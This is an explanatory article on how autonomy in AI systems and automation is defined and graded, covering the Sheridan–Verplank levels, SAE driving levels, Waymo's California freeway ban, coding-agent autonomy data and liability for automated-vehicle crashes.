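# Levels of autonomy in AI systems, from single devices to whole organisations

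## What it means for a machine to decide for itself

An AI system's autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. The word covers a wide range of machines. A thermostat switches a boiler on and off for years unattended. A driverless taxi carries a passenger across a city. A coding agent, which is software that writes and runs programs at a user's request, may work for most of an hour before anyone reads the result. AI companies have also put AI models in charge of small shops, where the models buy stock and set prices. Several scales grade autonomy, including a ten-level one from the 1970s and the one carmakers use for driving systems. Most of them measure how independent a machine is of people rather than how much people have handed over to it, which often matters more for judging what could go wrong.

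### Automation, autonomy and self-government

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, use a similar encyclopaedia definition and point out that it does not require a computer, so a water mill would qualify. They treat "automated" and "autonomous" as closely related. To count the articles on the subject in fifty years of one journal, they searched for both words together and found 218 articles out of 3,249.

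A machine is automated to the extent that it does the work, and autonomous to the extent that it makes the choices that come up during the work. A factory arm that repeats one recorded movement all day is automated but has no autonomy, because it makes no choices. If engineers add a camera and software that picks which part to lift next, the arm gains some autonomy, even if it lifts no more parts than before.

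Engineers use "autonomy" roughly as that example suggests, to mean acting without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or payments. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term "AI agent". The AI company OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while that of Anthropic, another AI company, stresses the model's control over its own process and tools.

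Philosophers mean something more demanding by autonomy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks used the word for self-governing city-states and almost never for persons. Modern moral philosophy applies it to persons. In one version, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it is the capacity to examine one's basic desires and values, revise them if there is reason to, and act on the ones that survive. For Kant, it was the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, and the basis of the respect that people owe one another. Independence is only part of autonomy in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats the capacity to rule oneself as the core of the concept, and raises the possibility that independence has no fixed meaning until we know which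 kinds of independence self-rule requires.

By that standard a thermostat has no autonomy, since it has no values to examine. A driverless taxi also falls short, because it does not reconsider whether its destination is worth going to. Whether any AI model could meet the standard is disputed, but the answer matters little for questions of delegation, because a system can spend a company's money badly without endorsing any desire of its own. The ambiguity matters mainly for blame. On some philosophical views autonomy goes together with moral and legal responsibility, so calling a machine autonomous can suggest that it is responsible for what it does, even though the engineering sense of the word does not imply this.

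The engineering sense of autonomy has passed into law. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in part as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that legislators left the definition unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

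The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, require little independence of an AI system and exclude on this ground only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Software that waits for a person to type something and then produces an answer by itself is independent enough. Most exclusions come from a separate condition, that the system must infer from its input how to generate its output. Software that only executes rules written by people does not meet this condition. The guidelines don't mention thermostats, but an ordinary one, which compares a reading with a setting and closes a switch, would presumably pass the independence test easily and still fall outside the EU's AI Act because it does not infer.

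### Degree, scope, capability and permission

A system's degree of autonomy is how much of a given task it decides and does without a person's input, approval or correction. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, recruitment software that picks out a candidate for a manager to consider makes a recommendation, but the same pick becomes a decision if the employer lets it take effect automatically. Only the manager's role differs between the two cases. The degree of autonomy also applies to a particular task, not to the machine as a whole. Philosophers similarly allow that an addicted smoker can govern her life in general but not her smoking.

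Scope of delegation is the range of decisions that someone hands to a system, and the people, money and time those decisions affect. Software that fills one vacancy has a much narrower scope than software that also proposes how many people the firm should employ and what to pay them, even if a manager approves every proposal.

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Permission is what it may do without asking, within limits set by its developer, its user or the law. A coding agent capable of deleting a company's customer records still has that capability when its user gives it read-only access, but it only has permission to read them.

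Permission can change quickly, as it did for driverless taxis in California in November 2026. Waymo, which runs them, had stopped its freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and had restarted them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic in San Francisco. From 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*) by adding a restriction to the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Doubts about the cars' capability prompted the order, but that capability did not change when the order took effect. The service continued on surface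 streets, providing more than half a million trips a week.

People can also give a system less autonomy than it is able to handle. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a better model came out, which suggests that something besides capability contributed, perhaps users' growing willingness to leave the agent alone. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That seems plausible, but Anthropic sells the agent, and duration is a rough proxy for autonomy because a better model may finish sooner.

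Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, which a developer can make independently of the agent's capability. On their account, a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

### Four cases

A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A thermostat's principal is the householder, and a coding agent's is its user. A taxi arguably has two, because the passenger chooses the destination and the company decides nearly everything else about the drive. The table shows four cases that differ in what the principal has delegated to the system. The last column shows who is affected first by a mistake, which may not be whoever is legally liable for it.

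| Case | What it decides | Who set the goal | Who can intervene, and how quickly | Who bears a mistake first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | When to switch the heating on and off | The householder, by choosing a temperature | Anyone in the room, in seconds | The household, in cold rooms or a fuel bill |
| Driverless taxi | Speed, lane and every manoeuvre | The passenger (destination) and the company (how to drive) | Remote staff, within moments, if the car sends a request; a regulator, within days | Passengers and others on the road, then the company |
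| Coding agent | Which files to change and which commands to run | The user, in a written request | The user, at once if watching, otherwise after the work is done | The user and whoever relies on the program |
| AI managing a shop | What to stock, from whom, and at what price | The owner, in broad terms such as making a profit | The owner, at once in principle; in practice when the accounts or a complaint reveal a problem | The owner, then suppliers and customers |

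In the column on intervention, a fast connection does not imply a fast correction. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who do not watch its cars continuously but answer specific requests from the car's software, which can use or discard their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay was negligible, at around 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. The main limit is that staff rely on the car to report a difficulty, and a car whose software has failed to recognise a construction zone will presumably not send a request. Correction then has to come from outside, and in November it took the regulator five days from the second incident.

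Users of the coding agent Claude Code are becoming less involved in its individual actions. Since August 2026, an automated check has by default replaced the user in approving each step on Anthropic's individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

The shop differs from the thermostat mostly in its goal. A setting of 20 degrees fully specifies the thermostat's goal, but an instruction to make a profit leaves open how soon, at whose expense, by selling what, and whether the shop should still be in the same trade next year. If the owner does not decide these points, the AI will, even if the owner never meant to delegate them.

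### The thermostat puzzle

The thermostat acts more independently than most of the advanced systems. It runs day and night, nobody approves its actions, and its owners forget it is there. A scale that measured only human involvement would place it well above a coding agent whose user reads every change, even though nobody considers a thermostat powerful.

The puzzle remains even if one replies that a thermostat decides nothing because it only carries out a decision its designer made once. The EU's condition about inference draws a similar line. But a thermostat that learns when people come home and predicts how long the rooms will take to warm does infer, and the law might well count it as an AI system, though it is still only a thermostat. Conversely, Janssen and colleagues mention systems that monitor power plants and can raise or lower the cooling. As they understand it, these systems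 tend to rely on if-then rules. Such a system works much like a simple thermostat, yet a fault in it could be a disaster.

The bedroom and power plant cases differ in scope. The thermostat can take only two actions and affects one home, and if it makes the room too cold, someone can turn a dial. Feng and colleagues describe a software equivalent, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. This agent has a high degree of autonomy, although it can do very little with it.

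Anthropic's study comes close to measuring this. The company had its own model, Claude, rate a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4, and moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. These ratings are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The method also rates each action separately, so it does not measure the combined effect of a long series of actions.

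That last limitation is serious for a shop. No single stock order is dangerous, but a year of slightly bad orders can ruin the owner, even if a careful person would have approved every one. Someone who delegates a task has usually decided what would count as finishing it, and can check the result. Delegating a whole business also hands over the choice of tasks, including which to drop, whom to pay and what to commit to for next year. Yet the system running the business could easily have less autonomy than the thermostat if the owner insists on approving every large purchase. A scale of independence therefore will not settle the matter. It also matters what changes when people delegate an organisation instead of a task.

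## Scales that divide a task between person and machine

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person could control an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could yet do an unfamiliar job by itself. Sheridan and Verplank favoured a middle course called supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions and the computer works alone for short periods while the person watches and steps in when necessary.

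In one example, a program directed a robotic arm in a laboratory to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered the steps: grip, turn by 180 degrees, pull. If the arm met resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program returned to the turning step. The computer decided only whether the nut had come free, and the operator made all the other decisions.

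In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying force smoothly. Such a list assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

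### The ten levels

Most later authors use a summary of the levels from 2000, which the table follows.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who chooses | Who acts | What the person hears from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person | The person | Nothing |
| 2 | The computer, which offers a full set | The person | The person | All the options |
| 3 | The computer, which narrows them to a few | The person | The person | A shortlist |
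| 4 | The computer, which suggests one | The person, who may ignore the suggestion | The person | One suggestion |
| 5 | The computer | The computer, if the person approves | The computer | A request for approval |
| 6 | The computer | The computer, unless the person vetoes in time | The computer | A warning before it acts |
| 7 | The computer | The computer | The computer | A report every time |
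| 8 | The computer | The computer | The computer | A report if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer | The computer | The computer | A report if the computer decides to give one |
| 10 | The computer | The computer | The computer | Nothing; it ignores the person |

Different things change at different points on the scale. From level 1 to level 4 the computer takes over more of the search for options, but the person still chooses and acts. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the operator falls asleep, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead with every action at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts without consent, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the person. This reporting can still matter a good deal, because someone who never learns of a bad action cannot prevent the next one.

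The numbers therefore rank the levels but do not imply that the steps between them are equally large. Going from 5 to 6 removes the need for consent, while going from 8 to 9 changes who decides whether there will be a report. The scale is still useful for describing a particular arrangement. A coding agent whose user approves each command is at level 5 for running commands. The recruitment software in the European Commission's example is at level 4 if a manager considers its pick, and at level 7 or above if the pick takes effect automatically.

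### Four stages instead of one

The ten levels describe how a decision is made and carried out, but not how the information behind it is obtained. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage gets its own level, so a system has four ratings.

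An airliner's collision-avoidance equipment, for example, queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses their replies to work out their distance and altitude. It then calculates whether any of them will come too close. If one will, it announces a manoeuvre, such as a climb, which in most aircraft the pilot flies by hand. The first two stages run without anyone's approval, so they rate perhaps 8. The decision stage rates about 4, because the equipment suggests one manoeuvre and the pilot chooses whether to follow it, and the action stage rates 1.

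If the equipment were given a single rating, it would probably be 4, because it suggests an action. But software that recommends a route from weather and fuel figures typed in by the pilot would also get a 4, and that pilot can check the recommendation against the figures. A pilot in cloud who hears an instruction to climb has no independent view of the other aircraft and only seconds to respond. Airline procedures also require pilots to follow the instruction at once unless doing so would be unsafe. In practice the pilot has much less control than the 4 suggests, mostly because of the first two stages, which a single rating doesn't show.

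Some Airbus models can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot. This raises the rating for action to 6 or 7, depending on how one counts the pilot's ability to disconnect the autopilot, and leaves the other three ratings unchanged. An engineer can see from the profile which part of the task the airline has automated by buying this option.

Profiles are harder to compare than single numbers, and researchers soon wanted a single number again. Wickens, in his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), defines a "degree of automation" that rises both with higher levels and with automation of later stages. This measure can rank two systems when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. It can't rank a system that does all the analysis but takes no action against one that only carries out what a person has worked out, unless someone decides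 how much each stage counts.

### Whether levels help designers

In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published descriptions of the ten levels "more seriously than were expected" (reported in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). His textbook adds that the original paper was not meant to guide design. By 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had judged the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

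Levels can guide design only if they help an engineer choosing between, say, level 5 and level 7 predict how the work will go in each case. The main candidate for such a prediction is what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while everything works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails, because the people in charge have lost track of the situation. A 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies and found this pattern.

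Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, deny that the finding carries over to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance, which can range from −1 to 1, was about −0.8 in one of the four, 1 in another and 0 in the remaining two. Four small studies with a few levels each cannot rule out an effect, but their results disagreed on whether more automation helped, which left control-room designers with little to go on.

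Jamieson and Skraaning also describe two industries that tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines began with policies that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that do not follow a hierarchy, so they rewrote the policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on the levels. At a workshop in 2014, the group's speaker, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the group considered the idea an abstraction and not "fit for purpose".

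Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the study did not properly test the effect, because a valve in the simulated plant stuck while the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. Working software that helps people handle faults might well improve their response. They add that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did follow the predicted trend.

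The point about the valve seems right, and it greatly weakens the simulator study as a test of the effect. Evidence from real workplaces is still missing, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open there. Wickens wrote in 2013 that the trade-offs are "far from inevitable", since good displays and training might reduce them. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the model as one that researchers can both simplify and elaborate to meet some of its critics' concerns. None of this answers the airlines' complaint, which was about description, because better predictions for each level would not help them if their cockpits have no levels.

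The two sides are closer on practice than on theory. David Kaber, an industrial engineer whose paper set off much of this exchange, wants more detailed levels that describe how people respond to each. But in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), he recommends the original kind of scale only for the first phase of a project, when engineers are working out which divisions of work are feasible, and other methods for testing and operation. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that the abstraction may not hold up beyond conceptual design. Both positions are compatible with using a scale to start a discussion, which is roughly what Sheridan says he intended.

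### Interdependence and a second dimension

Other critics want to replace the levels altogether. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who work on cooperation between people and robots, think that dividing up the work is the wrong place to start. They and their colleagues developed a method, summarised by Kaber, called "co-active design", in which engineers first analyse how the person and the machine will depend on each other, then decide what to automate. A machine can do its part perfectly and still cause trouble if the people around it cannot see what it is doing or redirect it.

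On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told one crew to descend, and seconds later the collision-avoidance equipment in that cockpit advised a climb. The crew obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, as its own equipment advised, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The equipment worked in both cockpits, but the controller did not know what it had advised. Rating how each cockpit divided its work between crew and equipment would not have exposed that gap.

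The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman insists that computers "are not teammates". He objects to the levels because they form a single line, on which more automation has to mean less human control. He finds the same mistake in the six levels that carmakers use for driving systems, and admits that his own textbook repeated it. He proposes treating automation and human control as two separate dimensions. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, and the effort is part of the pleasure. For complex tasks that designers do not yet understand well, Shneiderman recommends aiming for high automation and high human control.

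Too much automation and too much human control can both cause deaths. Among his examples of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor and that the pilots' manual did not mention. With too much human control, a pilot could engage reverse thrust in mid-air and destroy the aircraft, so engineers install an interlock that prevents it until the landing gear detects the ground.

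The two dimensions may not be independent. For any single decision, giving the machine more say does seem to give the person less. Shneiderman's surgical robot avoids this trade-off because it involves more than one decision. The surgeon chooses where to cut, and the machine turns the surgeon's movement into a finer one than a hand could make. The four-stage model can record this as a low rating for deciding and a higher one for acting. His proposal therefore differs less from the older scales than it appears to, although he is right that a designer who thinks in terms of a single scale could easily miss this combination.

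His chart also has a gap, because neither of its dimensions measures harm. He places clocks, mousetraps and land mines together in the corner for low automation and low control. A mousetrap and a land mine differ in the harm they can do, as do the thermostat and the power plant's cooling system.

### What the scales take for granted

All these scales, including the two-dimensional one, describe how a person and a machine share control of a task. To apply one, somebody must first define the task, which is easy for removing a nut or avoiding a collision but harder when the work changes from hour to hour and the parties can stand in for each other. According to Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar objects that levels record who does what now, but not who could do it if circumstances changed.

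The ten levels also assume that only one person works with the machine. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with the automated systems, and whether those exchanges should take place in the open. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. Kaber's paper also notes the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Level 6, for example, does not specify how much blame a person should bear for an action they had only a few seconds to veto.

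Finally, the scale doesn't cover setting the goal. In the 1978 wording, a computer at level 10 may decide whether the job should be done at all, but no level covers choosing a different job. This hardly mattered for undersea work, because nobody expected the arm to decide which bolts needed attention. It matters for an AI that manages a shop, because the AI might decide to stop selling books and open a café.

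## Appliances and vehicles: independence within fixed limits

A robot vacuum cleaner maps the rooms, chooses its own route around the furniture and returns to its dock when the battery runs low, usually while its owner is out. On the ten-level scale it would rate at least 7 for this. Few owners worry, because the machine weighs a few kilograms, moves slowly and cannot leave the floor it is on. If it chooses badly, it may scratch a table leg or drag dirt across a rug.

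Designers make autonomous appliances safe mostly by limiting what they can do, so nobody has to check their decisions. Car designers can't do this, because a car too light and slow to hurt anyone would be useless. Instead, they limit the conditions in which the car drives itself and decide who takes over when those conditions end.

### Household devices as products

The law treats a thermostat or a vacuum cleaner as a product, like a toaster. After an accident, the main question is whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly applies rules of this kind to software. As amended by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write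 it into their own law, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Suppose a manufacturer sends its thermostats a faulty update, the heating stays off, and a frozen pipe bursts and floods a flat. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

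The householder still has to prove that the thermostat was defective and that the defect caused the flood, which could be hard with software that learns. A court must therefore presume either point if the householder shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, including the flooded carpet. It does not cover a year of high fuel bills from a thermostat that heats an empty flat, or a leak of pictures from a vacuum cleaner's camera unless the leak damages someone's health. Data-protection law may help with such a leak.

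The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, mostly excludes domestic vacuum cleaners because rules on electrical and radio equipment already cover them. It does apply to robot lawnmowers, which have blades. If a machine's control system learns, the regulation requires the manufacturer to design the machine so that it never acts outside its defined task and movement space.

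### Six levels of driving

The usual scale for cars comes from a standard the industry calls J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision but still current.

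The standard covers the "dynamic driving task", everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so someone must still make those decisions even for a car at the highest level.

Four questions determine the level, and the last two concern the fallback and the operational design domain. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system was designed for, which can include types of road, weather, speeds, times of day and a geographic boundary. The fallback is whoever responds when the system fails or leaves that domain, either by driving on or by bringing the car to a stable stop.

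| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | The driver | The driver | Within set conditions |
| 2, partial automation | The system | The driver | The driver | Within set conditions |
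| 3, conditional automation | The system | The system | A person, when the system asks | Within set conditions |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | The system | Within set conditions |
| 5, full automation | The system | The system | The system | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. Conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to the car in front, is also at Level 0. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can move between several levels in a single trip.

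The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to the roles it designed the system and the driver to have. SAE does not believe that any set of tests could establish the level. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still meant to take over when needed, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver is ready to brake. The level therefore describes how driving is meant to be divided between the system and the driver. It is a poor guide to how well the car drives, and a manufacturer that wants its customers to remain responsible can in effect keep a feature at Level 2 however good it becomes.

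### Why a Level 4 car may do less than a Level 2 car

Adaptive cruise control, now common, is Level 1 because it keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 despite its name. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in when it makes a mistake.

Waymo's taxis are still at Level 4 when remote staff advise them, because SAE distinguishes advice from driving. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car encounters unexpected roadworks, requests a new path from a person elsewhere, and then follows it by itself. If the car needed that person to take over driving, it would be at Level 3.

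The Tesla can attempt a far wider range of journeys than the Waymo. Its owner can switch the system on in a town that no Tesla engineer has visited, while a Waymo will not leave its service area. Since November, Waymos also may not use freeways in California, but this ban did not change their level of autonomy.

SAE gives a more extreme example, the driverless shuttles that have carried passengers around airports for decades. They are Level 4 but run on a fixed course behind barriers, and SAE acknowledges that a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. It describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and Level 4 is not better than Level 3. SAE also admits that, for simplicity, the standard combines the system's role and the conditions in which it works into one scale, though the two are separate. An accurate description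 has to give both the level and those conditions, known as the operational design domain.

The operational design domain is the closest thing in J3016 to a measure of scope, but it leaves out how much damage a vehicle could do. A 40-tonne lorry and a small delivery van could have the same domain and the same level of automation, even though the lorry would do far more damage in a crash.

### Handing the wheel back

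At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again. SAE compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for one. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre, without being prompted.

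*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. Drivers took under three seconds on average. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, and slower when they were holding a phone or something similar.

An average like this is not much use for setting a time limit, because the slow drivers matter most. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a real car would have travelled between 60 and 800 metres. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. Some of the delay was probably sensible, since the drivers had time available. But the fast times in urgent experiments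 are only partly reassuring, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening.

De Winter and colleagues describe this loss of understanding as one of six general pitfalls of automation. They also point to studies in which automated driving made people more aware of the road, apparently because they had attention to spare and a reason to use it. These findings support the case for Level 2, where drivers are supposed to keep watching, more than the case for Level 3, whose main attraction is that drivers can do something else.

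UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it begins an emergency stop. The regulation originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, at which a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but not for the slowest. The automatic stop reduces the danger when a driver responds too late, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

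Haptic shared control avoids the handover by keeping the driver's hands on the wheel. The steering wheel pushes gently towards the path the computer has calculated, and the driver can feel the push and resist it. De Winter and his co-authors disagree about whether this is better than trading control, where the driver and the computer take turns driving. One argues that sharing keeps drivers involved and lets them catch the computer's errors. Another replies that trading is the more promising way to make roads safer. Earlier work by de Winter found that sharing improved performance only slightly over driving by hand. The co-authors agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

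The other way is to design the car to handle failures itself instead of handing control to a person. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had dropped a system that relied on handovers after test users dozed, put on make-up and played with their phones at speed. A Level 4 system is harder to build for the same road, but its safety doesn't depend on how quickly a passenger can take over.

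### Whether the levels mislead buyers

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) collects the complaints against J3016. It cites a survey, published by Ilse Harms and colleagues in 2021, which found that before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, 92% of consumers there thought that many brands were already selling self-driving cars.

People were clearly confused, but the survey cannot show that the levels were the cause. SAE wrote the standard for specialists, and most buyers have probably seen far more advertisements than engineering documents. Harms and colleagues also found that drivers feel less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contains "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had deceptively marketed Autopilot, its older Level 2 system.

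The levels themselves are partly to blame. Although SAE calls them labels, numbers from 0 to 5 look like a ladder, and journalists and carmakers describe them as one. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is also getting harder for drivers to notice. Kim and colleagues mention newer Level 2 systems that change lanes without a driver's command and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Such a car feels much like a Level 3 car, but its driver must watch the road at all times.

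Even specialists can misapply the SAE levels. Kim and colleagues give lane-keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but SAE excludes it by name because it only nudges the car back occasionally. They describe continuous steering, which SAE calls lane centring.

Several groups have proposed simpler vocabularies. The car-safety body Euro NCAP and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute both use the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving. In the institute's version, the driver is fully responsible in assisted driving, must take back control when asked in automated driving, and has nothing to do in autonomous driving. This covers what buyers most need to know, which is whether they can look away, though they might not understand it. Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues looked for better names for the levels and found no ideal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Kim and colleagues' evidence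 about what drivers need is thin, since it comes mainly from a three-hour workshop where seven experts spoke on behalf of drivers, manufacturers and policymakers.

### Who answers for a crash

SAE stresses that its roles are technical and do not decide legal responsibility. A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how far technical roles and legal responsibility can diverge. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

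Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so under SAE's definitions McGee was the driver throughout, including while he was looking for the phone. In August 2025 a Miami jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* explains that the jury decided Autopilot's design and rollout had encouraged drivers to be inattentive. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, and the verdict cost it $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

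Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the dispute moved to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award, or at least to cut the punitive part to three times the compensation (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law. If the limit counts only Tesla's own share of the compensation, it would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to about $128 million. A smaller award would not change the more important finding that a manufacturer can be partly liable for an accident even when its customer was supposed to be watching.

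The EU's new directive could be harsher on a manufacturer in Tesla's position. A court judging whether a car is defective has to consider how people can be expected to use it, and it is easy to foresee that some drivers will trust it too much. If the court found the car defective, the driver's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed an injured bystander, though the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the driver afterwards. Only the injured person's own fault could reduce the amount owed. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so a division of fault like the jury's 33% would not have limited what they could claim from the manufacturer.

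Both systems work out responsibility after the crash, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of it beforehand. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it, and a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must register as its "authorised self-driving entity". That company answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but still has other duties, such as insuring it. If the car asks the user to take over, this immunity ends after a set transition period, whether or not the user has responded. A car without such a user needs a licensed operator.

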